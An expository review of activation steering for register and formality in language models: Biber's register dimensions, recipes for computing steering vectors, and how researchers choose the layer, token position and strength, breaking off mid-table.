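# Steering formality, style and register in language models with activation vectors

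## What register is, and how adding a vector can change it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it generates text. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Researchers have used this method to steer sentiment, truthfulness and refusals. They have also steered register, which is whether an answer reads like a legal notice, a text message, a poem or a lab report. The method needs access to the model's internals, so most experiments on register use open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run.

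One argument for using a vector, rather than asking a chatbot to be more formal, is that it gives the user finer control. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that a prompt offers only vague gradations, such as "negative" and "extremely negative", whereas a vector comes with a number that the user can raise or lower.

### Register, genre, style and formality

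Take the plain sentence "Ice will close the bridge tomorrow" and rewrite it four ways.

| Form | Version |
|---|---|
| Formal | We regret to inform residents that ice will necessitate the closure of the bridge tomorrow. |
| Casual | heads up, they're shutting the bridge tomorrow, it's way too icy |
| Poetic | Tomorrow none shall cross; the bridge belongs to the ice. |
| Technical | Bridge closure, 24 h from 00:00: ice on deck exceeds 5 mm limit. |

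These are differences of register, the way of writing that suits a situation. The linguists Biber and Conrad say in *Register, Genre, and Style* that the features of a register serve a function. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are talking to each other, while a news report has few of them because its author isn't addressing anyone in particular. A genre is a kind of document with its own conventions, some of which may appear only once in a text, like the greeting that opens a letter. The poetic line above has the register of a poem but not the genre, because it has no verse form.

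Style is the broadest of the three terms and means how something is said rather than what is said. Biber and Conrad use it more narrowly, for the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period. Machine-learning researchers use it much more loosely. Konen and colleagues, for example, count positive sentiment, anger and Shakespearean English as styles.

Formality is the register contrast that researchers study most, but it has no settled definition. Some scholars define it by social distance and shared knowledge, others by the absence of slang and bad grammar. For *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, Pavlick and Tetreault had five annotators rate each sentence from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for emails and 0.79 for answers on a question-and-answer site, but only 0.39 for news. The standard also shifts with the genre.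 "He bought and bought and never stopped" scored −2.2 among news sentences but would hardly stand out as sloppy on a web forum.

It is hard to change a sentence's register without changing its content. The technical version of the bridge sentence adds a start time and a safety limit, and the formal version adds an expression of regret. Pavlick and Tetreault saw the same thing when they had people rewrite 1,000 informal sentences more formally. In a sample of 100 rewrites, 16% added information that was in the surrounding text but not in the original sentence.

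### A bundle of features

When people made sentences formal in the same sample, half of the rewrites changed capitalisation, 39% changed punctuation, a third paraphrased something, and 16% expanded a contraction. Formality can't be reduced to any one of these edits. More generally, Biber and Conrad note that very few registers have a word or construction of their own. Conversation and news reports both use nouns and pronouns, but in very different proportions.

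Douglas Biber analysed this statistically in 1988. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) describes his method. He counted 67 linguistic features in texts from 15 written and 6 spoken registers of English, then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of variables that rise and fall together. The strongest grouping, Dimension 1, has contractions, first- and second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs, questions and hedges at one end, and nouns, long words, prepositions and adjectives at the other. A text with a lot from one end tends to have little from the other. Later studies add nominalisations to the noun end. These are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "closure" in the formal notice above. Sentence length is another clue, and Pavlick and Tetreault include it in their statistical model for predicting formality.

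A text's position on the dimension is the sum of its scores on these features, with features at the noun end counted as negative. Face-to-face conversation averages about 35, personal letters about 20, general fiction roughly 0 and academic prose about −15. A text's register accounts for 84.3% of the variation in these scores.

Each of Biber's dimensions is a direction in a space of feature counts, so linguists had found something like a line from casual to formal long before anyone looked for one inside a neural network. Biber identified six basic dimensions for English. Dimension 2, for instance, separates narrative from everything else by past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns. Fiction scores high on Dimension 2 but near the middle of Dimension 1.

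### Why predicting text requires register

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts its weights so that it gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a huge collection of documents. The kind of document affects which token is likely to come next. "Ok, see ya later" is an ordinary end to a conversation, but Biber and Conrad observe that it would be almost inconceivable as the end of a textbook.

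Suppose, for illustration, that half the training text is chat, where writers choose "don't" over "do not" 80% of the time, and half is research papers, where they do so 5% of the time. A model with no information about register does best by giving "don't" the average probability, 42.5%. Its average error, measured as cross-entropy, is about 0.98 bits per choice. A model that distinguishes the two registers reduces this to about 0.50 bits. Distinguishing registers also reduces error on other contractions, pronouns and choices between long and short words, so training rewards any internal signal that separates registers.

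Konen and colleagues found direct evidence that models carry such signals. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. At layers 18 to 20, the classifiers separated positive from negative restaurant reviews almost perfectly, and they did similarly well at distinguishing Shakespeare's sentences from modern translations. But a much simpler program could recognize Shakespeare by words like "thou", so this is weak evidence of anything as abstract as register. It also doesn't show whether changing the signal would change the output, as Konen and colleagues acknowledge.

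In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) suspect that prediction also limits what a prompt can do. They imagine a model trained only on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain machinery for eloquence and machinery for mathematics, but an accurate predictor would give eloquent mathematics a low probability, so perhaps no prompt would bring it out. Intervening on the internal state might activate both at once. The example is extreme, because real training data contain plenty of well-written mathematics. For common registers, the argument gives little reason to expect a vector to beat a prompt.

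### Activations, layers and the residual stream

The model converts each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token, while Alpaca-7B uses 4,096. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

A layer does not replace the list it receives. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. The list at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original numbers and everything that earlier layers have contributed. They call this running sum the residual stream. If h₁ is the residual stream as it enters a layer and f is what that layer computes, then the stream leaves the layer as

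h₂ = h₁ + f(h₁)

The function f combines two kinds of computation. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so a greeting at the top of a letter can influence the sign-off at the bottom. The other computation works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Steering puts one more term into the sum:

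h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, which has as many numbers as h, and α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the activation is unchanged. A larger α moves it further along v, and a negative α moves it the opposite way, so a formality vector becomes an informality vector. All later layers compute from h' instead of h. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, which helps explain why adding a vector at a middle layer can still change the words the model produces.

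*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) is one attempt to connect this equation with text prediction. It describes a model as if it assigned odds to a concept, with steering shifting the starting odds. The log of the odds shifts in proportion to α, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve as α changes. Multiplying the odds by nine raises a probability of 10% to 50% and one of 50% to 90%, but it raises 90% only to about 99%. In the paper's experiments, effects were roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and tapered off beyond that, which fits this curve.

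### The assumption that a trait is a direction

Any vector v can be added to a model's activations, even one made of random numbers. Steering is useful only if some particular v represents a trait such as formality and later layers respond to it as that trait. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a trait corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in the space of activations.

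In its ideal form, the hypothesis also holds that independent traits have directions at right angles to one another, so a user could change one trait without affecting the others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this cannot hold in general. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more than d independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and changing one concept will also change others.

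That covers the ideal case, but the practical one is still fairly open. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, and a small overlap may do little harm. For register, the choice of examples is a more worrying problem. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction taken from a limited set of contrasting texts may pick up other traits that occur alongside the target. Formal texts, for example, are on average about more serious subjects than casual ones, so a direction for formality might also pick up seriousness.

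Steering can work even if the linearity hypothesis holds only approximately or locally, according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which bases this claim on how many traits researchers have already steered. Braun (2026) is less optimistic in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. He steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found that steering was more reliable where the differences within individual pairs of examples pointed the same way. He concludes that steering becomes unreliable where a single direction approximates the trait poorly. His result doesn't show whether a single direction approximates register well, because answering two-choice questions is very different from writing a page of prose.

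### From single sentences to styles

The first steering vectors took a lot of computation to make. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze the weights of the smallest GPT-2 and used gradient descent (repeated small corrections) to find a vector that would make it produce one given sentence. With the vector added in the middle layers, the model reproduced sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia almost word for word. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews, did the same for 100 negative ones, and added the difference between the two averages to the vector for a new sentence. At a strength of 1.5, this changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting the difference at the same strength turned a sentence praising the taste of the food into repetitive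 text about bitter taste.

In 2023, Turner and colleagues computed a vector without the search. They ran the model on two opposed prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the activations of a new prompt. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, put wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. Instead of using a single pair of prompts, Konen and colleagues then averaged activations over three labelled collections of text: restaurant reviews, Reddit comments sorted by emotion, and Shakespeare alongside modern translations. Recording the activations took at most 8 hours per collection, whereas training vectors by the 2022 approach took 100 to 150. Variants of this averaging are now a common way to compute v. Most of this early work concerned sentiment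 and topic, and only the Shakespeare collection comes close to contrasting registers.

### What a user has to find out

A register is a combination of features, and a vector might change only one of them, so fewer contractions would not be enough to show that the register had changed. Human judgement is also an imperfect measure, since raters agreed poorly about the formality of news.

The user also has to check what else the vector changed. Konen and colleagues found that too large an α sometimes produced nonsense, which is easy to spot. A slight loss of accuracy in an answer that has become more formal is much harder to notice.

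One vector may not be enough to change register. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, doubt that it is enough for an individual author's style, which they describe as an interplay of word choice, sentence rhythm, organisation and perspective. Formality might be simpler, but Biber needed six dimensions to describe how English varies across registers.

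## Choosing example texts and computing a direction

To compute a steering vector, researchers usually collect texts in the target register and texts in a contrasting one, run both sets through the model, and subtract the contrasting set's average activation from the target set's. Choosing the texts is harder than doing the subtraction, because any average difference between the two sets ends up in the vector, including differences unrelated to register.

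### Averages over labelled texts

Konen and colleagues started from collections that already carried labels, such as Shakespeare's lines and their modern translations. They recorded the activation for each text at a chosen layer and computed

v = h̄(target style) − h̄(all other styles)

where h̄ is the average activation over a group of texts. With two registers, "all other styles" just means the contrasting register, and the casual vector is the formal vector with its sign reversed. With four registers this no longer holds. The formal vector would then run from a blend of casual, poetic and technical writing towards formal writing, so there is no reason to expect that subtracting it would produce casual text in particular.

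The texts don't have to come in pairs, which makes data fairly easy to find. For example, the restaurant reviews were 542,000 unrelated texts, each labeled positive or negative.

### The same questions with and without a style instruction

A user who has no labelled collection can get the model to supply the contrast. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, gave chat models the same 10,000 harmless instructions twice. The first time there was no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The second time a system prompt described a style, such as poetic, concise or pessimistic. They read the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

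v = (1/n) Σ [h_style(xᵢ) − h_neutral(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the i-th instruction and n is 10,000. They then scaled v to length 1.

Both halves contain the same instructions, so the topics of those instructions cancel, but whatever the system prompt contains besides style does not. Xu and Sheng's prompt for pessimism tells the model to be ironic and self-deprecating, but also to believe that human existence is meaningless and that technology only speeds up destruction. A vector from this prompt probably contains opinions as well as a tone. Similarly, a formality prompt that mentioned business letters could add that topic to the vector.

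The persona-vector recipe, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model write out its answers and takes the activations from those. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, applied it to 36 writing preferences, including formal and informal tone:

1. A strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes instructions that ask for the trait, instructions that ask for its absence, and everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
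2. The model that the researchers want to steer answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The researchers keep answers above 50 from the positive side and below 50 from the negative side.
4. They average the activations over all tokens of the remaining answers on each side, and subtract the negative average from the positive one.

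The two recipes also differ in what they subtract. Xu and Sheng subtract the model's default behaviour, while Subbiah and colleagues subtract answers written to avoid the trait. This may matter for formality because chat models tend to write fairly formal prose by default, so a comparison with the default could leave only a small difference to average.

A few questions may be enough to compute a direction. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes vectors computed from 20 questions, each combined with five system prompts in favour of a behaviour and five against it, for 200 combinations. But these vectors targeted behaviours rather than registers.

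### Which token to read

Xu and Sheng read the activation just before the answer begins, and Subbiah and colleagues average over the answer itself. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested how much this choice matters. They steered three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, always by adding a vector, and varied the text and the token from which the vector came. An answer counted as a success if a model judge found the target trait in it and considered it readable. These are the average success rates, using the best layer and strength in each case:

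| Text the model reads | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The method closest to averaging over labelled texts has the lowest figure. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the activation at the end of the prompt is useful for steering because the model is about to start writing in the requested way, whereas later activations mostly reflect what it has already written.

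They consider style a partial exception. Halfway through an answer full of emoji, the model is still about to write more emoji, so an average over the answer captures some of the useful state. To check this, they took the vectors computed from whole exchanges and removed the component along a direction computed from states just before the answer. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

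The table is only weak evidence about formality, because style makes up a quarter of each score and the style targets are things like flattery, anger and rhetorical questions. The rest of the score comes from making the model mention a particular thing, refuse a request or talk nonsense.

### Rewrites of one text

Another way to hold the topic constant is to use the same text in two registers. With n pairs,

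v = (1/n) Σ [h(formalᵢ) − h(casualᵢ)]

Averaging the differences between pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the casual average from the formal average, because the order of adding and subtracting doesn't matter. Pairing improves v only because the rewriter kept the content the same on both sides. Pairing also lets a researcher check whether the individual differences point the same way, which was associated with more reliable steering in Braun's experiments.

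Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, built Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC), which contains 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences. They took informal sentences from the forum's sections on entertainment and music and on family and relationships, and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them formally. For example, "Gotta see both sides of the story" became "You have to consider both sides of the story." In 2025, *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* still called GYAFC a standard benchmark for changing the formality of text.

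GYAFC is an obvious source for a formality vector, and its informal and formal sentences are similar in length, averaging 11.93 and 12.56 words in the entertainment and music section. But the formal sentences aren't very formal. Rao and Tetreault's classifier, which counts scores above 0 as formal, gives the informal sentences an average of −1.06 and the formal rewrites 0.12. The classifier's scores correlate with human ratings at only 0.56, but they suggest that the vector would run from sloppy to roughly neutral. It is unclear whether adding more of the vector would take the model from neutral prose to a legal notice.

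In a sample of GYAFC's rewrites, 47% paraphrased a phrase, 46% changed capitalisation and 40% changed punctuation, but only 12% expanded a contraction. Capitalisation and punctuation could therefore account for much of the direction. Rao and Tetreault also left out all questions when they selected sentences. Questions are a feature of the conversational end of Biber's Dimension 1, so a vector computed from GYAFC would not be based on any examples of that difference.

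### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained tool that splits an activation into many features, few of them active at once. Each feature has a decoder vector, which is the direction it contributes when the SAE rebuilds the activation. If a researcher can find k features that go with informal language, their average is a steering vector:

v = (1/k) Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for such features in Gemma-2-9B-IT by comparing sentences that use a word as slang with sentences that use it literally. They scored each feature by

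Δᵢ = P(feature i is active | slang) − P(feature i is active | literal)

For instance, a feature active on 30% of slang words and 5% of literal ones would score 0.25. At layer 20, they kept the ten features that ranked in the top 100 for English, Hebrew and Russian alike.

In this recipe the example texts determine which features to use, but their activations never enter v directly. If a topic happens to be more common in the slang sentences, it can affect the vector only by getting a topic feature onto the list, where a researcher might notice it. However, the recipe requires an SAE already trained for the model and layer in question, so Kialy and colleagues could not search all layers.

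### Optimising the vector

The 2022 method of Subramani, Suresh and Peters uses gradient descent instead of recorded activations. For a target sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, the vector it looks for is

z = argmax Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

Konen and colleagues did this for many sentences, then subtracted the average z for all other styles from the average z for the target style. Each search started from a random vector and ran for up to 400 rounds. To keep the time manageable, they used only texts of up to 50 characters, which would exclude all four versions of the bridge sentence. They also discarded vectors that reproduced their sentence badly. This left 470 reviews and 491 sentences for the Shakespeare contrast, but only 89 Reddit comments for six emotions.

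Each z has to encode a particular sentence, including its topic, and only averaging removes this content. Averaging about 15 comments per emotion will not remove much of it, which is a serious problem. The optimised vectors also steered more weakly than those from recorded activations, and Konen and colleagues recommend recording activations instead.

### What the recipes cost

| Recipe | Example | Data | Computing |
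|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts | Konen and colleagues | up to 542,000 texts per collection | at most 8 hours per collection on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor |
| With and without a style prompt | Xu and Sheng | 10,000 instructions and one style prompt | two readings of each instruction |
| Answers under opposed instructions | Subbiah and colleagues | about 5,000 generated answers per trait | two A100s, plus calls to two commercial models |
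| Rewrites | Rao and Tetreault (pairs only) | 110,000 pairs, written by paid workers | one reading of each text |
| SAE features | Kialy and colleagues | 8,621 labelled sentences | a ready-made SAE with 131,072 features |
| Gradient descent | Konen and colleagues | texts of up to 50 characters | 100 to 150 hours per collection on one A100 |

Optimisation is by far the slowest recipe. For the restaurant reviews, it took 150 hours to get 470 usable sentences, or about 19 minutes each. In the other recipes, people's time is likely to cost more than the computing, especially if they write the pairs by hand. Anyone who changes models can reuse the texts but has to compute v again, because the numbers in one model's activations mean nothing in another model.

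### When the examples differ in more than register

Suppose that an activation consisted of only two numbers, the first tracking formality and the second tracking length. The formal examples average (5, 4). The casual examples happen to be shorter and average (2, 2). The difference of means is

v = (5, 4) − (2, 2) = (3, 2)

Adding this vector makes the output more formal, but it also makes it longer. Changing the strength doesn't help, since 2v is (6, 4) and has the same proportions. The solution is to choose casual texts that are as long as the formal ones, so that their average becomes (2, 4):

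v = (5, 4) − (2, 4) = (3, 0)

This vector changes formality and leaves length alone.

More examples would not have fixed the original vector. Suppose individual texts vary along the length axis with a standard deviation of 4. Chance would typically shift the second number of v by about 0.57 with 100 texts in each set and by about 0.06 with 10,000, but the systematic difference of 2 would remain. Adding texts reduces only the chance differences between the sets, so a small, carefully matched collection can give a better vector than a large, poorly matched one.

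Topic, vocabulary and sentiment can cause the same trouble as length. Konen and colleagues steered Alpaca-7B with a vector for positive restaurant reviews and asked it what a typical family's day was like in 1980. The answer was cheerful, but it was mostly about a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a dinner with a great variety of flavours. It's slightly surprising that the subtraction didn't remove food from the vector, since the negative examples were restaurant reviews too. Perhaps happy customers write about the food and unhappy ones about the service. If so, taking both sets from the same website isn't enough, because they also have to discuss the same things equally often.

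### Matching the examples, and its limits

Paraphrasing a text in another register is the most direct way to hold its content constant, though some differences in content remain, as they did in Pavlick and Tetreault's rewrites. Pairs can also be matched too closely. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and syntax. This makes sense for a trait like conscientiousness, but for register, matching syntax would remove part of the target, because formal and casual English differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. Matching length is also debatable, because longer sentences help make a text look formal. The user has to decide which differences belong to the register before matching anything.

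Asking about many topics, such as coffee, exercise and public speaking, keeps any single subject from dominating the vector. But the examples may still all belong to one genre, in this case short answers to everyday questions. Subbiah and colleagues found that many of their vectors had less effect when the model was writing emails or summaries.

Filtering by a model judge removes answers where the model ignored the instruction. It keeps answers that followed the instruction but also changed in some other way, such as a formal answer twice as long as its casual counterpart. Chen and colleagues checked this judge against human judgments only for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which are very different from formality.

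Kialy and colleagues used words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" and "sick", so that the word alone would not reveal the register. They had GPT-4o-mini label each use, and its labels had a precision of at least 0.92 in all three languages. But the rest of the sentence can still change in topic and sentiment along with register. In one of their examples, somebody had better go home before being sick, and in another, a car looks sick with its new wheels. The first is about illness and the second is a compliment. They acknowledge this problem and doubt that anyone could separate register from meaning completely. Slang is also only one part of informal English.

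*Pairing by activation.* If the positive and negative texts don't come in matched pairs, software can pair their activations by similarity. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) takes the activation at each token of the positive texts, finds the most similar activation among the negative texts in the same batch, and subtracts it. This should pair similar words in similar contexts. It helps little if a subject appears in only one set, because even the nearest match will be about something else.

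*Subtracting the end of the prompt.* Ye and colleagues build a prompt from an instruction, three worked examples, a new question and the first words of an answer. They then run only the question and those first words, and subtract the resulting activation:

v = average of [h(full prompt) − h(question and first words only)]

This removes information about the question itself from the activation. It had a higher success rate than subtracting ordinary contrasting prompts: 0.86 versus 0.60 on Gemma-2-9B-IT, 0.73 versus 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.55 versus 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. These scores again cover other targets as well as style. Anything the instruction and the worked examples have in common stays in the vector, so if all three examples of formal writing are long, v will still encode length.

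### StyleVector: one writer's habits

A personal style is harder to match than formality, because nobody has written the same email both as themselves and in no style at all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, get around this by having a general-purpose model write the neutral version. Their method, StyleVector, takes each task xᵢ that a user has done before, such as writing a headline for an article. It compares the user's own text yᵢ with a generic text ŷᵢ that GPT-3.5 wrote for the same task:

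Δᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The activation comes from the last token of each text. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of turning these differences into a vector:

- The mean difference is the average of all Δᵢ.
- Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the user's texts from the generic ones.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the unit vector v that maximises Σ (Δᵢ · v)², which is the direction along which the differences are largest. It has no preferred sign, so somebody has to check which way leads towards the user's style.

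All three methods improved on the unsteered model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and Zhang and colleagues chose the mean difference for its simplicity. Preparing a vector took 12 to 27 seconds per user and 0.01 MB of storage, compared with 62 to 132 seconds and 17 MB for fine-tuning.

The measure of success was ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with what the user wrote. It rose from 0.109 to 0.137 for titles of academic papers and from 0.251 to 0.283 for paraphrased tweets, but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 for abstracts. Word overlap is a crude measure of style, because a headline can also gain overlap by having the right subject or length.

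Each vector might also partly represent the difference between human and machine writing, because the user's texts all come from a person and the generic texts all come from GPT-3.5. It must represent more than that, since the vectors of different users fall into clusters with recognisable habits. Headlines in one cluster tend to start with a number and end with a note in brackets. For another user, the tokens closest to the vector included a colon, "for" and the end of the word "Tips". Steering with that vector produced the headline "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The colon is clearly style, but "Tips" at least partly reflects the content of this person's writing.

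Zhang and colleagues say that their subtraction may not separate style from content perfectly. They also note that one person may write formal emails and casual posts. A single vector would average the two and might suit neither. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) deals with this by sorting a user's examples into clusters and computing a separate vector for each.

### Causal-Steer: the same text through two models

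Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, keep the text identical and change the model instead. They first fine-tune the model on formal texts with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The training pulls the activations of formal texts together and pushes them away from those of informal texts. Then they run a text dᵢ through the model with and without the added weights:

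Δᵢ = f(M_formal, dᵢ) − f(M_base, dᵢ)

Here f is the output of one layer's token-by-token computation, averaged over the answer. The method repeats this for informal texts with a second set of weights and reverses the sign of those differences. Each difference compares two readings of the same text, so the text's topic should largely cancel out.

They combine the differences by first using PCA to keep the eight directions along which the differences vary most, discarding the rest as noise. Then they take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. It is less sensitive to unusual examples than the mean. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. For the values 3, 3, 3, 3 and 23, the median is 3 and the mean is 7.

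With GPT-4.1 scoring formality from 1 to 10 and giving ordinary model output a 5, the results were as follows:

| Method | Formality, steering towards formal | Fluency | Formality, steering towards informal | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 6.83 | 6.25 | 2.30 | 8.08 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.61 | 8.66 | 2.22 | 7.73 |

Causal-Steer is much better at making text formal. For informal text, the judge rated the methods almost equally, although a separate formality classifier scored Causal-Steer's output as less formal (0.20 against 0.32).

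Wang and colleagues computed their formality vector from 16,000 matched sentence pairs, after GPT-4.1 had written a question for each pair and turned the sentences into answers. This experiment therefore doesn't test their claim, in the paper's subtitle, of style control "without parallel corpora", meaning without matched texts. Their better evidence concerns conceptual complexity, the difference between a layperson's explanation and an expert's, which is close to a technical register. They trained one version on simple answers only and steered in the opposite direction to get complex ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the judge rated the difficulty of the results at 8.40, almost the same as the 8.42 for the version trained on both kinds of answers.

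If the formal training texts are longer than the informal ones, the added weights can learn length along with formality, and the difference Δᵢ will then contain both, even though the same text is run twice. GPT-4.1's instructions required the two versions to have the same meaning but not the same length, and allowed it to expand the answers.

Wang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to measure its effect on complexity. Replacing the geometric median with a mean lowered the difficulty score from 8.42 to 8.24. Reading only the last token of the answer lowered it to 4.26, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the last token is a poor choice once the answer is complete. Removing PCA changed complex answers little but lowered the accuracy score for simple answers from 6.85 to 5.20. Averaging over all the tokens had the largest effect, and a plain difference of means can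 do that without the fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues ran on four A100s.

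## Adding the direction: layer, position and strength

After computing v, the user has to choose which layers and tokens to add it to, and at what strength. These settings depend on each other. A strength that has no effect at one layer can turn the output into gibberish at another, so most researchers choose the settings by trial and error.

### Which layers

Researchers usually steer the middle of the model or slightly past it. Subbiah and colleagues tried layers 16 and 20 in models with 28 and 32 layers. Tran and colleagues added their vectors to every layer from 8 to 18 of the 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 11 to 31 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. Researchers may avoid both ends because later layers can overwrite a vector added near the start, and a vector added near the end has few layers left in which to affect word choice.

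Probing can suggest which layers to try. Tran and colleagues took texts by the target author and by someone else, projected their activations onto the style direction at each layer, and counted how often the target author's text scored higher. Most aspects of style were easiest to separate in the middle layers.

Steering can fail at a layer where a classifier can tell two registers apart. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a classifier had over 93% accuracy at every layer of a 26-layer model, yet steering the early layers had no effect. The paper's explanation is that the concept has to line up with the model's output projection, the final step that turns an activation into word probabilities. Its steering tests involved subjects like arithmetic and geography, but the problem is probably worse for register, because a classifier can identify informal text from a word like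 "gonna" at the first layer, before the model has done much processing.

The more reliable method is a validation sweep, steering with each candidate layer and comparing the outputs. Xu and Sheng compute a direction at every layer except the first and last 5%, generate answers with each direction, and have GPT-4 pick the best. In the selection prompt they publish, they ask for the layer with the fewest refusals, so it's unclear how GPT-4 compared styles.

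*TopoSteer* (2026) ranks layers without a sweep, using the activations already recorded to compute v. It ranks them by how the differences between contrasting examples are spread out. The score depends on the total length of the links needed to connect all these differences. A few unusual examples can inflate that length, so the method also reports the longest link's share of it.

The best layer may also change from one prompt to the next. *Where to Steer* (2026) proposes choosing one layer per input. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) extends this to several layers and tests it on two 8-billion-parameter models with yes/no questions about six traits. On questions about cognitive enhancement, steering the same three layers of Llama-3-8B for every question raised the probability of the target answer by 15.7 percentage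 points, while steering the best three layers for each question raised it by 38.9.

Finding those layers requires knowing the target answer, so Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a small network to rank layers from the prompt alone. Their system adds the vector at the top-ranked layer, runs a short test, adds the next layer, and stops when the gain levels off. The ranking recovered 93% of the best possible improvement on Llama and 65% on the other model, Aya-Expanse-8B. It is unclear whether this would work for register, because the short test relies on the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and there is no measure of formality that simple.

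Their results also show why steering more layers can reduce fluency. The vectors at neighbouring middle layers point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 on Llama, so steering a second layer largely repeats the effect of steering the first. For one trait on Llama, with a strength of 1 at every layer, steering three layers caused 30 severe losses of fluency, compared with 261 for four layers and 624 for five.

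### Which tokens

The user can add v while the model reads the prompt, while it writes the answer, or both. Because of attention, even a change at a single token can affect everything after it. In their paper on the cylindrical representation hypothesis, Gao and colleagues compared four options from earlier research, all with a difference of means, and used very different maximum strengths:

| Tokens steered | Maximum α, Gemma | Maximum α, Llama |
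|---|---|---|
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every output token | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The strength limit for steering the whole prompt was at most a tenth of the limit for steering only the last token, perhaps because steering the whole prompt distorts the question as well as the answer. More surprisingly, the limit for steering every output token was the same as for steering a single prompt token.

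Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, tested whether steering only the first generated token is enough. They steered Mistral-7B-Instruct towards other languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal English, and first-token steering generally failed. In one case they asked in English for two types of desert and steered towards Italian. The model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". First-token steering appeared to work for formal text, but Mistral writes formally even without steering.

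*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that steering can have the same effect on attention as adding words to the prompt, but that each extra steered token can add conditions that must hold for the match to last as the text continues. Steering more tokens therefore does not necessarily make the effect more robust. For register, however, Scalena and colleagues' experiments are more relevant, and their results favour steering throughout the answer.

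### What the number α means

The value of α alone doesn't determine how far an activation moves. The size of the push is α times the length of v, and its effect depends on how large the activation was to begin with. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports a relative strength alongside α:

η = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and ‖h‖ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. Both vary enormously. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives measurements for three models, steered with vectors of length 1:

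| Model | Average activation length | Largest α in the standard range | Largest α as a share of the activation |
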